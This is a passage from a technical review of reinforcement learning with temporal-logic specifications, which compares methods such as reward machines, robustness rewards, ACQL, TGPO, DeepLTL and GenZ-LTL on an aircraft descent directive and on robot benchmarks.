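Another approach is to drop discounting and score a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for avoiding a region. It fails for the patrol if the reward machine depends only on the labels, because a policy that visits the checkpoint more often gets a higher average. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves this with a reward machine that also tracks the system's states and actions. The machine gives the full reward at every step of particular loops that satisfy the formula, however rarely those loops pass the checkpoint. The method covers all of LTL and needs no prior knowledge of probabilities,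 but it reaches the best policy only in the limit of infinite training.

In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (October 2026), Chang and Bansal found that ordinary Q-learning also works without a discount, provided the aircraft cannot put off the end of the run forever. A holding pattern breaks this condition. Without a discount, the estimated value of circling is the value of the best action after one more circuit, which may be to circle again, so an estimate that is too high can sustain itself indefinitely.

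A standard way to remove such loops is to merge each region where the aircraft could stay forever into a single state. Including the remaining fuel in the state also removes them, because then no state repeats during a flight and every flight ends. The goal becomes "end the flight in 'after B'", and its estimated value converges to the highest achievable probability of satisfying the directive.

Earlier methods with this guarantee had to estimate every transition probability. For a million states and ten actions, they could have to store ten trillion numbers, while Chang and Bansal's method stores about ten million estimates and as many visit counts. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version of their algorithm converged to the best value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method. These results are for tables with one entry for each state and action,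 and the proof does not cover a neural network that flies an aircraft from continuous measurements.

### What a finite number of practice flights can guarantee

An engineer can't use convergence in the limit to decide when to stop training. A more useful guarantee would be that the policy is probably close to the best one after a known number of simulated steps. Computer scientists call this a *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, guarantee. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

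Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning there is a fixed number of steps *H* after which every run has definitely satisfied or violated it. "Stay high for 100 steps" is finitary, but "never enter Z" and "eventually pass B" are not, so the untimed descent directive isn't either.

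Their argument works roughly as follows. Suppose an aircraft is in a holding pattern and the policy chooses between two settings on each circuit. Both settings usually leave the aircraft in the pattern, but with a small probability *p*, one takes it to B and the other takes it into Z. The learning algorithm can only guess which setting does which until it observes an exit.

The chance of seeing no exit in *N* circuits is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible worlds. To keep the probability of failure below δ, the algorithm therefore needs

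*N* ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 90% confidence, that is 161 circuits if *p* is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Since *p* is unknown and could be even smaller, no fixed number of circuits is enough. The choice matters however small *p* is, because with unlimited time the right setting always reaches B and the wrong one always ends in Z.

Yang and colleagues turn any non-finitary formula into a version of this problem. When they ran several published algorithms on small examples, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as *p* fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for reaching a goal and for avoiding a region.

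A PAC guarantee is possible despite the theorem if an engineer has extra knowledge about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, start without knowing that probability and keep refining an estimate of it. Their method converges to the best policy, but with no known bound on how long this takes. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives a finite-sample guarantee for tasks that involve returning to a place repeatedly, but the number of samples depends on structural properties of the environment.

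Real flights end, which gives another way around it. If the directive covers only the next 600 seconds, sampled once a second, it is finitary and the theorem allows a guarantee. In the holding pattern, if *p* is one in a million, even the right setting reaches B within 600 circuits only 0.06% of the time. Choosing the wrong setting lowers the chance of success by at most 0.06 percentage points, so with the time limit the algorithm no longer has to identify the right one.

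A time limit also removes the discounting problem. Training can use a discount of 1 and give a single reward of 1 if the flight ends in "after B". The expected reward then equals the probability of satisfying the directive, provided the policy's inputs include the time remaining.

This makes the theorem less of an obstacle for aviation than it first appears, but the guarantee is still far out of reach in practice. Describing an aircraft by six quantities with 100 possible values each gives a trillion states. The number of samples required for a worst-case guarantee grows at least in proportion to the number of states and to 1/ε², so a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points requires around 10¹⁸ simulated steps, or over 30,000 years at a million steps per second. Neural networks learn from far fewer samples because they generalize between similar states, but then the guarantee doesn't apply. The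 guarantee is also only that a policy is close to the best one available, so if every route to B is dangerous, a near-optimal policy is dangerous too.

### When rewards are too rare

A policy that starts with random control inputs may fly for a very long time before it passes B legally. If it succeeds on one flight in 10,000, the other 9,999 all receive zero reward, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the flights that came close from the rest.

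One remedy relies on the engineer knowing the whole automaton. A simulated step at 2,800 ft is legal in "after B" and a violation in "before B", so software can record both outcomes whichever state the automaton was in. Voloshin and colleagues use this idea, as do Shao and Kwiatkowska. Shao and Kwiatkowska tested their method on a slippery eight-by-eight grid, where its policies reached the best performance after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely started to improve after 1.2 million.

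Another remedy is to use robustness rewards, which depend on the margin by which the policy satisfies the formula. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses these margins only for safety and gets the rest of its training signal from the structure of the automaton. Its algorithm, ACQL, extracts two things for each automaton state.

The *safety condition* is whatever keeps the automaton out of states from which it can never succeed. In "before B" this is ¬*z* ∧ (*h* ∨ *b*), which means staying out of Z and either staying high or passing B. In "after B" it is just ¬*z*, so the altitude floor no longer applies once the aircraft has passed B. The *subgoals* are the places the aircraft must reach to make progress. In "before B" the subgoal is B.

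The policy receives the current subgoal as an input, so it can learn from flights that miss. If an aircraft aims for B and ends up two miles to the north, the software relabels the flight as a successful attempt to reach that other point. This technique, hindsight experience replay, gives the policy practice at reaching various points. For each action, a separate network estimates the lowest safety margin over the rest of the run, and the policy picks the most rewarding action with a positive estimate.

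Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL in simulation against two other methods. The Logical Options Framework trains a separate policy for each subgoal and deducts 1,000 points for each unsafe step. The other method uses a reward machine with extra rewards for progress and ends the run when the policy breaks a safety rule. These are the average success rates for a simulated quadcopter, over five training runs for each method and task:

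| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1, then goal 2 | 100% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Reach both goals in any order | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Reach a goal and never enter a zone | 95.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Avoid a zone until goal 1, then reach goal 2 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep looping between goals and never enter a zone | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |

The task with "until" is the most similar to the descent directive because its restriction also ends partway through. The Logical Options Framework performed about as well as ACQL on tasks without a forbidden zone but did badly on the others, which suggests that even a penalty of 1,000 points per step is a poor way to express "never". For the looping task, a run counted as a success if it completed one loop safely.

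Hindsight replay contributed most of the improvement. Across all three simulated robots and every task except looping, ACQL succeeded 91.5% of the time with hindsight replay and 12.9% without it. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm with three subgoals and two obstacles. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on a real arm in a storage cabinet.

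Training was not always reliable. On the "until" task, a simulated robot that moves as a point averaged a 60% success rate over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. Those figures are possible only if three of the policies always succeeded and two always failed. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so an engineer would have to test each trained policy separately.

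The safety rule also has a gap because it only requires the *expected* lowest margin to be positive. If half the flights stay 500 m clear of Z and the other half go 100 m inside it, the average is 200 m clear and the rule is satisfied. This matters little when the aircraft's motion is almost predictable, but could matter a great deal in gusty wind. ACQL also works only for formulas whose automaton needs no jump. These include the descent directive but not "settle in the holding pattern for good".

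### When the automaton is too large

In the worst case, the size of an automaton grows double-exponentially with the size of the formula. If a formula of size *n* needs 2 to the power of 2ⁿ states, then one of size 3 needs 256 states and one of size 5 needs over four billion. Most mission patterns need far fewer. Visiting ten waypoints in a fixed order takes about 11 states, and visiting them in any order takes 1,024, one for each set of waypoints already visited. Still, an operator who combines several such clauses can quickly get an automaton too large to build.

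*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, November 2026) describes a method that doesn't build an automaton. One neural network, the predictor, uses the whole flight so far to estimate the probability that the aircraft will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions based on the aircraft's current state and the predictor's internal features, which are the numbers from which the predictor computes its estimate. These features replace the automaton state. Software still has to check each completed flight against the specification, because the predictor learns from those results.

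The features can replace the automaton state if different automaton states lead to different chances of success. An aircraft at 2,800 ft has very different chances of success before and after B, so a good predictor has to distinguish the two cases. Brozovich and colleagues prove that the method loses nothing if, at every position, the chances of success for any two automaton states differ by more than four times the predictor's error.

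That assumption can easily fail. Suppose an aircraft must visit waypoints P and Q in either order and is now halfway between them. Its chance of success may be the same whether it has visited only P or only Q, but it must turn toward Q in the first case and toward P in the second. The predictor's features may still differ between the two cases, but the proof no longer guarantees that they do.

In a test, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting landmarks without entering a forbidden area or hitting another robot. Actor-Predictor earned 25% more reward than CyclER, a method that uses the automaton, and 60% more than Voloshin and colleagues' method. The difference from CyclER was smaller than the variation between CyclER's training runs, so it is weak evidence of an advantage. Actor-Predictor was also the slowest to learn. More interestingly, it did about as well as the other two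 methods or better without ever receiving the automaton state.

It can also handle tasks that no finite automaton can represent, such as doing one job any number of times and then another the same number of times. Even an automaton that counts only to 15 needs 137 states for this. In a grid world, Actor-Predictor learned to do each job nine times in four of five training runs and only once in the fifth, while CyclER reached two. Limited fuel means an aircraft never has to count without limit, but a counter can still make its automaton inconveniently large.

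To find out what the predictor had learned, Brozovich and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the true automaton state from the predictor's internal values. It was right about 99.6% of the time for the two robot tasks and 94% of the time for the counting task. An explicit automaton always gives the right state if its labels are correct. At one decision per second, an error rate of 0.4% would mean two or three wrong states in a ten-minute flight, and a single wrong state before B could make the aircraft descend too early.

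There is little reason to accept that risk for the descent directive. Its automaton has three states, or a little over a hundred with the timer, so an engineer can check every transition by hand, which isn't possible with a predictor's features. Actor-Predictor makes more sense for a long mission with many interacting clauses, where the alternative may be to leave some clauses out.

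## Rewarding a policy by its margin of satisfaction

An automaton can record that an aircraft broke the speed clause, but it treats one knot outside the band the same as thirty. The robustness of a signal temporal logic (STL) formula measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula, with negative values for violations. Many researchers use robustness as a training reward. A policy that misses the band by 10 knots then scores better than one that misses by 30, so the reward can guide learning before the policy first satisfies the formula.

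### Computing robustness

Donzé and Maler defined the score in 2010. The table gives the rules as Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) restate them in *TGPO*, where ρ(φ, *t*) is the robustness of φ at time *t*.

| Formula | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|
| predicate μ ≥ 0 | the value of μ at time *t* |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, *t*) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, *t*) and ρ(φ₂, *t*) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of the two |
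| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, *t′*) for *t′* from *t*+*a* to *t*+*b* |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, *t′*) over the same times |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | for each *t′* from *t*+*a* to *t*+*b*, take the smaller of ρ(φ₂, *t′*) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, ·) from *t* to *t′*; then take the largest result |

In the speed clause, the condition |*V* − 140| ≤ 5 has the margin 5 − |*V* − 140|. Suppose the recorder takes three samples in the window, at 138, 143 and 147 knots. Their margins are 3, 2 and −2. "Always" takes the smallest, so the robustness is −2: at its worst, the aircraft was 2 knots outside the band.

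The altitude floor uses "until". In the made-up descent, sampled once a minute, the aircraft was at 3,600 ft and 3,200 ft before B and at 2,900 ft at the first sample past it. The rule in the table applies the floor to that first sample too, so the flight scores −100 on the floor. Under the LTL definition used earlier, the floor applies only up to the sample before, and the same flight scores +200.

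### Problems with scoring the worst moment

Three samples of 147 knots also score −2. If the policy learns to correct two of them, the score stays at −2, so the learning algorithm doesn't reward the improvement. At one sample a second, the window holds 61 samples, and the score rises only if the worst one improves.

Another problem is that the score compares margins in feet with margins in knots. Suppose an aircraft flies 200 ft below the floor before B and 30 knots too fast after it. The margins are −200 and −25, so the whole directive scores −200, and it would still score −200 if the speed were perfect. Better speed control doesn't raise the score until the aircraft is less than 25 ft below the floor. When the policy satisfies both clauses, the speed margin limits the score instead. That margin can never exceed 5, so an altitude margin of 600 ft scores no higher than one of 6 ft.

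The usual remedy is to scale the margins. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) divides the speed error of a simulated F-16 by the set speed. With a set speed of 500 ft per second and a tolerance of 5%, an error of 10 ft per second leaves a margin of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. For the descent directive, an engineer could divide altitude margins by 100 ft and speed margins by 5 knots. The flight above would then score −2 for altitude and −5 for speed, so speed would become the worst fault. Scaling never changes whether a flight satisfies the formula, but it changes which fault the policy learns to fix first, and a pilot's directive doesn't specify that order.

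Averaging robustness over many flights can hide violations, as with ACQL's safety rule. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) therefore does not maximize the average. A policy that always stays 1 knot inside the speed band averages 1. A policy that holds exactly 140 knots, 5 knots inside the band, on 60% of flights and is 4 knots outside it on the rest averages 1.4. Maximizing the average would select the second policy, even though it violates the speed limits on 40% of flights.

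Beirami and Islam's results may show the same problem. They tested one learned throttle policy with two run-time filters on its commands, 20 times with each. In a moderately difficult test, only the version with the slightly higher average robustness, 0.021 against 0.020, failed a run. In the hardest test, both versions reportedly averaged 0.017, although one satisfied the formula 15 times and the other 19. Those figures can't all be right, because the tolerance in that test was 2%. No run could score above 0.02, so a version that failed a quarter of its runs could not average more than 0.015.

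### Smooth and averaged scores

To give credit for every sample, an engineer can replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, use

smooth min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = −(1/*k*) ln(e^(−*kx*₁) + … + e^(−*kx*ₙ)),

where *k* sets how closely it follows the true minimum. Another option is to average. The last column of the table averages only the shortfalls, counting samples inside the band as zero, and uses the ordinary minimum if there are no shortfalls.

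| Speeds (kt) | Minimum | Smooth, *k* = 1 | Smooth, *k* = 10 | Plain average | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138, 143, 147 | −2 | −2.02 | −2.00 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 147, 147, 147 | −2 | −3.10 | −2.11 | −2 | −2 |
| 144, 144, 144 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

With *k* = 1, fixing two of the three bad samples raises the score by more than a point. But the smooth score can have the wrong sign: an aircraft that holds 144 knots satisfies the clause and still scores −0.10. The error can be as large as ln(*n*)/*k* for *n* samples, so with 61 samples and *k* = 1, holding a perfect 140 knots scores 0.89 instead of 5. For "eventually", the smooth maximum overestimates the true maximum, so it can give a positive score to a flight that never did what the formula required.

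A larger *k* reduces the error but again gives little credit for fixing only some of the samples. Meng and Fan trained with *k* = 500, where fixing two of the three samples gains about 0.002. In their driving task, the policy satisfied the formula 54% of the time with *k* = 1, 95% with *k* = 10 and 96% with values from 100 to 10,000, so accuracy mattered more than partial credit, at least in that task.

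The plain average is worse because it gives a positive score to a flight that broke the speed limit. Averaging the shortfalls keeps the right sign, but the result is no longer a margin in knots, and it gives little weight to brief, severe violations. One second at 170 knots in an otherwise perfect minute scores −0.41, while a whole minute at 146 knots scores −1. That ranking may suit a speed clause, but it would not suit zone Z, where a brief, deep incursion could be more dangerous than a long, shallow one.

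### Why the reward depends on the past

A reward based on robustness needs a memory, just as the altitude floor does. An aircraft flying at 140 knots 90 seconds after B may have held that speed since the window opened, or it may have touched 160 knots 20 seconds ago and already violated the speed clause. The final score is also available only when the window closes, so the algorithm has to work out which of many control inputs caused it.

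One remedy is to give the policy its past samples as extra inputs. Meng, Chen and Fan trace this approach to a 2016 method by Aksaray and colleagues. Two minutes of flight, at ten samples a second and six quantities per sample, would add 7,200 inputs. A more compact method, from Venkataraman and colleagues in 2020, keeps one flag for each part of the formula, but it handles at most two layers of nested temporal operators. For the speed clause alone, a timer and the lowest margin so far would be enough, assuming the aircraft passes B once.

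Bozkurt and colleagues add clocks to a reward machine. Whenever an event starts a deadline, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list, which the policy receives as an input. The list holds up to 50 entries, and any deadline that doesn't fit counts as a failure.

The tests used five simulated systems, including a cart with a pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. The system had to reach a target on the right and then one on the left without leaving a permitted range. A harder formula also required it to return to the center within 30 steps of visiting either target. The baselines received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, or used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. The baselines' reward was robustness, updated at every step.

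On the easier formula, Bozkurt and colleagues report that their policies quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%. The baselines were competitive on only one of the five systems. On the harder formula, the new method was still optimal or nearly optimal, while the baselines did much worse. The results are mostly curves smoothed by taking the best of several neighboring evaluations, so they make the policies look somewhat more reliable than they were.

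They also trained a version that ignored margins and recorded only whether each condition was true. It satisfied the formulas almost as often as the full version, though usually by smaller margins. So the memory seems to have mattered more than the margins for learning to satisfy the formulas at all.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) combines the two ideas differently. An engineer designs the reward machine by hand and uses short STL formulas to trigger its transitions. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on grids of increasing size. The baseline used the same training algorithm but rewarded only opening the door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, the new method averaged a reward of 0.98 over five training runs and the baseline 0.20. Failure earns zero and a quick success nearly one, so the baseline's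 average and spread imply that it succeeded in one of its five runs. Much of the difference probably comes from the new method's extra reward for finding the key, which could be given without temporal logic.

### Training through the formula

Reinforcement learning discovers by trial and error which control inputs would raise the score, whereas Meng and Fan calculate this directly. Their network takes a starting state and outputs the next 10 to 25 control inputs. A model of the vehicle predicts the resulting trajectory, and the software scores it by its smooth robustness. Every step is differentiable, so the software can calculate how each network weight affects the score and adjust the weights to raise it. Because the score covers the whole predicted trajectory, the method doesn't need a separate reward at each step.

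They also cap the score at 0.5, so that training concentrates on trajectories that fail or barely succeed. The cap would reverse the ranking of the two speed policies above. The policy that is always 1 knot inside the band would average 0.5, and the one that fails 40% of the time would average −1.3.

The network makes a new plan at every step, so its time windows must be updated as time passes. One second after B, "from 60 to 120 seconds" should become "from 59 to 119", but a network without a clock would measure the original window from each new step, so the window would never get closer. Meng and Fan add a timer to the vehicle's state, as an engineer would to express the speed clause in LTL.

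They compared their method with reinforcement learning on six tasks. It was about as good on the simpler ones and 10 to 40% more accurate on the three harder ones, which involved a ship, a battery-powered robot and a robot arm. The reinforcement-learning baselines used either a hand-written reward, robustness, or a pass-or-fail reward for satisfaction. None of these was consistently the best, so robustness had no clear advantage over the pass-or-fail reward.

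Their accuracy figure is the share of short segments of a run that satisfy the formula, which can be much higher than the share of safe runs. When they moved one obstacle in the ship task and enlarged another, the network scored 54% for accuracy but 6% for safety, and most of the ships hit the first obstacle.

The method also needs a differentiable model of the vehicle. Meng, Chen and Fan tested a similar method on three simulated robots. It did well on a robot arm, did much worse on a quadcopter and failed completely on a four-legged robot, probably because the simulator's gradients were poor approximations.

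### Splitting a formula into timed subgoals

An instruction such as "eventually pass B" doesn't specify when, which makes it hard to reward progress. TGPO, the method of Meng, Chen and Fan, chooses the times first. The descent directive needs rewriting for this, because TGPO doesn't handle "or", and *b* → φ means ¬*b* ∨ φ. If the aircraft has to pass B within 300 seconds, one possible version is

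(*h* U[0,300] (*b* ∧ G[60,120](|*V* − 140| ≤ 5))) ∧ G[0,420] ¬*z*.

Suppose TGPO schedules B for 200 seconds. The formula then becomes a list of timed tasks:

- stay at or above 3,000 ft from 0 to 200 seconds;
- be at B at 200 seconds;
- hold the speed from 260 to 320 seconds;
- stay out of Z throughout.

The policy receives the schedule, a clock and a record of its progress as inputs. It is rewarded for being close to the current subgoal, for completing each subgoal and for finishing them all, and is penalized for entering a forbidden region. The robustness of the whole flight is added to the reward only at the end. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how well a schedule will turn out. Training uses a mixture of random schedules, schedules the critic rates highly and schedules that worked well before. After training, TGPO picks the schedule with the best estimate and the policy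 carries it out.

Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on five simulated systems with ten formulas each, half of them deeply nested. They trained every method seven times and evaluated it from 512 starting states. TGPO succeeded 87.5% of the time on a simple robot modeled as a point, slightly ahead of a policy given its past samples, at 84.1%. It succeeded 86.5% of the time on a quadcopter and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, while most of the baselines stayed below 10%. The comparison favored the baselines, which kept the best of ten attempts from each starting state, while TGPO had one attempt.

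The quadcopter runs lasted only ten seconds, much shorter than a descent. In longer point-robot runs of up to 1,000 steps, TGPO kept a high success rate, while the policies that relied on past samples, flags or a recurrent network got much worse. Meng and colleagues have tested TGPO only on tasks with at most five times to schedule.

They also removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered for the point robot:

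| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness of the whole run only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and penalty for forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| The same, plus a bonus for each subgoal | 49.8% |
| Robustness, penalty and closeness to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

Robustness on its own therefore did very badly, even though the policy had a clock and flags. Rewarding closeness to the current subgoal made the most difference. That reward is also a margin, but it measures one condition at a time and arrives at every step, so the policy gets credit for each small improvement. Removing the flags from the policy's memory cut the success rate in the fourth row from 84.6% to 47.5%, and removing the clock as well cut it to 11.4%.

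Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, decide even more before training. They use software to compute a moving region, or tube, and any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The reward at each moment is the distance to the edge of the tube, positive inside and negative outside, so the policy needs only the current state and the time.

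They demonstrated this on a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and a simulated spacecraft, but give only example trajectories and no satisfaction rates. In one version, the reward adds up the margins in each direction. With equal weights, an aircraft 50 m inside the tube vertically and 30 m outside it sideways would earn a positive reward, although it has left the tube. The tube also excludes other ways of satisfying the formula. If the tube requires the aircraft to pass B at 200 seconds, a headwind may make it impossible to follow, even though passing B at 220 seconds would still satisfy the formula.

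### Trading the margin against the task

Pilots also want to save time and fuel, so an engineer usually trains the policy on a sum,

task reward + λ × robustness,

where λ sets the exchange rate. This brings back the difficulty with penalties, since a large enough saving can outweigh a violation. There is also a new difficulty, because robustness keeps rising after the policy has satisfied the formula. If a second of flight costs 1 point and each extra 100 m of clearance from Z earns 2, the policy will fly a second longer for another 100 m even when it is already 5 km away.

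Meng and Fan's cap limits this, but it should be above zero, because a policy trained only to satisfy the formula has no room for error. In their driving task, accuracy on new cases was 79% with a cap of zero and 96% with a cap of 0.5, and higher caps made little difference.

*Co-learning Planning and Control Policies Constrained by Differentiable Logic Specifications* (Xiong, Lawson and colleagues, 2023) treats the formula as a constraint and lets the weight λ change during training. One network plans a path and another controls the robot along it. The planner learns to satisfy the formula through direct gradients, as in Meng and Fan's method, and learns by trial and error which paths the robot can complete quickly. On two tasks with a small wheeled robot, training took about 8 and 9 million samples, compared with 31 and 49 million for a reward machine.

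In experiments on simulated and real robots, the task reward helped the robot comply with the formula. A planner trained on the formula alone produced paths that satisfied it but could contain turns too sharp for the robot to follow. Depending on the task and the robot, 73 to 91% of simulated runs succeeded. When the planner also learned from the robot's travel time, and the controller trained on the planner's paths, 96 to 99% succeeded and the robots arrived sooner. On a real robot, successes rose from 4 out of 12 to 11 out of 12.

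### Satisfying the formula and missing its purpose

A high score is useful only if the formula captures what the pilot wants. For example, the robustness of the descent clause, "below 3,000 ft within five minutes of passing B", is how far below 3,000 ft the aircraft gets at its lowest point in those five minutes. On this clause alone, a steady descent to 2,000 ft scores 1,000, while a dive to 500 ft followed by a climb back to 3,600 ft scores 2,500.

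A policy that can't satisfy every clause may also choose the wrong one to break. Suppose its reward measures distance from B in nautical miles and speed in knots. A flight that passes B correctly and then holds 149 knots scores −4. A pilot would much prefer it to a flight that circles a mile short of B until the run ends, but the second flight scores −1 because it never triggers the speed clause.

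Gómez Ruiz and colleagues saw a similar problem in training. A cart with a pole had to go to region A, then go to region B and stay there. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some policies reached A and then stayed nearby, collecting 2 points per step without risking the journey to B. The researchers added an STL formula that ended the run if the cart stayed on A's side for 300 consecutive steps. The policy then learned the whole task in all ten training runs, but someone had to notice the problem before writing the formula.

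Sometimes the formula itself misstates the requirement. Jagabathula and colleagues say that their wheeled robot must avoid two obstacles for all 35 seconds of its mission, but their formula requires it to avoid the first only until 20 seconds and the second only from 20 to 30 seconds. The straight line between the centers of the robot's two targets runs through the second obstacle, so a robot that waited until 30 seconds and then drove along that line could still satisfy the formula.

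## Giving a trained policy a new formula in flight

If a controller closes a piece of airspace when the aircraft is ten miles from B, there is no time to retrain the policy. But a policy trained on many tasks can take the formula as an input, alongside position, altitude and speed, so a new formula doesn't require changing the network. Researchers call success on formulas that never appeared in training *zero-shot generalization*.

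### Three ways to give a network a formula

The most direct way to give a policy a new formula is to encode the formula as written. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats the formula as a tree. For (*h* U *b*) ∧ G¬*z*, "and" is at the top, with "until" and "always" below it. A graph neural network, which passes information along the tree's branches, turns the tree into a list of numbers for the policy. In a procedure called *progression*, software rewrites the formula after every step to leave only what remains to be done, so the policy needs no other record of its progress. Once the aircraft has passed B, for example, the formula shrinks to G¬*z*.

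Another way is to encode the automaton. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with RAD-embeddings, which train an encoder on many automata before the policy starts learning. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) then freezes the encoder while the policy trains. Two formulas that look different but mean the same thing have the same smallest finite automaton, so the policy can treat them alike. But these automata can't represent endless tasks such as a patrol.

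The third way is to split the formula into subgoals, much as ACQL does. The policy receives only what to reach and what to avoid, such as "reach B and stay out of Z".

### DeepLTL, step by step

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy on sequences of subgoals, without any formulas. Each practice run begins with a random sequence, such as "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow while avoiding red". The policy gets 1 point for completing the sequence and loses 1 for touching something it should avoid, which also ends the run. Training starts with single subgoals, moves on to longer sequences as the policy improves, and takes 15 million simulated steps.

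The network receives the robot's sensor readings and an encoding of the sequence. A recurrent network reads the sequence from last subgoal to first, because the earliest subgoals matter most for the next action.

When a formula arrives, software builds its automaton and searches for every path through it that satisfies the formula. Each path becomes a sequence of things to reach and avoid. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence from the current position. The policy follows the sequence with the highest estimate until the automaton changes state, and then the software chooses again.

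Comparing whole sequences helps the policy avoid bad routes. In one test, a robot could go to either a green or a yellow zone first, but a forbidden blue zone made green the riskier choice. DeepLTL succeeded 80% of the time and LTL2Action 50%. GCRL-LTL, an earlier subgoal method that ignores forbidden zones when it chooses a destination, succeeded 9% of the time.

DeepLTL also handled longer tasks than it had trained on. On a seven-by-seven grid of letters, it trained on sequences of at most three subgoals, but it visited 12 letters in order 98% of the time and completed six subgoals, with a different letter to avoid before each one, 95% of the time. On the second task, GCRL-LTL succeeded 62% of the time and LTL2Action 13%.

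However, Jackermeier and Abate discount every step to encourage efficient routes, so the policy may again prefer a risky shortcut to a safe detour. On the letter grid the discount is 0.94, which makes a reward worth 46% less if it arrives ten steps later. They describe how to use eventual discounting instead but do not test it.

### Formulas unlike those in training

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compared five methods on formulas like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, which had new structures or longer chains of subgoals. These are the results for a simulated robot that moves among colored zones:

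| Method | What the policy receives | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Violations, familiar | Violations, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the remaining formula | 58% | 4% | 21% | 40% |
| RAD-embeddings | the automaton | 92% | 69% | 6% | 15% |
| GCRL-LTL | a place to reach | 85% | 63% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 84% | 71% | 9% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | one subgoal, with what to avoid | 98% | 96% | 1% | 1% |

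The remaining runs ended without either satisfying or violating the formula. Encoding the written formula generalized worst, probably because a new formula gives the network a tree unlike those it was trained on. A new formula can still have subgoals that the policy was trained on many times.

GenZ-LTL comes from much the same research group as the benchmark, so others need to confirm its lead. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) explain that they expected it to generalize well because the policy receives only the current subgoal, so a long formula gives it the same kind of input as a short one. As in ACQL, a separate network estimates how close the policy will come to a violation, and training treats avoiding violations as a hard constraint.

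The difference was larger in long runs. On three endless tasks in the colored zones, with runs ten times as long as in training, DeepLTL's policies broke the safety rule in 13 to 39% of runs, depending on the task, while GenZ-LTL's broke it in 3 to 7%.

Working on one subgoal at a time also has a drawback, because the policy may complete one in a way that makes the next impossible. Suppose zone Z begins half a nautical mile beyond B and the aircraft reaches B at 140 knots, heading straight for Z. A turn at the standard rate of 3° per second carries it about three-quarters of a mile forward before it is flying parallel to the boundary, so it enters Z. GenZ-LTL can switch to another subgoal if the current one takes too long, and it reports failure when none are left. Its designers acknowledge that a failure doesn't prove the formula was impossible to satisfy, since a different earlier choice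 might have worked.

The size of a formula is a poor guide to how hard it is to satisfy. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a letter-grid formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82% of the time on a simple one that required the agent to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth, and then to reach a seventh. Forbidden letters can fill much of the grid and leave few safe routes.

A high average success rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy will satisfy the next formula. A policy with a 96% success rate might fail occasionally on every formula, or it might always fail on 4% of them. Jackermeier and Abate extend Voloshin and colleagues' bound to policies trained on many formulas, but the extended bound limits only the average shortfall and assumes eventual discounting, which the policies they tested didn't use.

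### TeLoGraF and timed formulas

A policy can receive the times and measurements in an STL formula as numbers. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) encodes the formula's tree with a graph neural network. Each node carries eight numbers that describe the type of operator, its time window, a region's position and size, and which side of an "until" the node is on.

For each of five simulated robots, they generated 40,000 random formulas from four templates:

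- reach one goal;
- reach some combination of goals;
- reach several goals in a strict order;
- reach some goals only after certain others.

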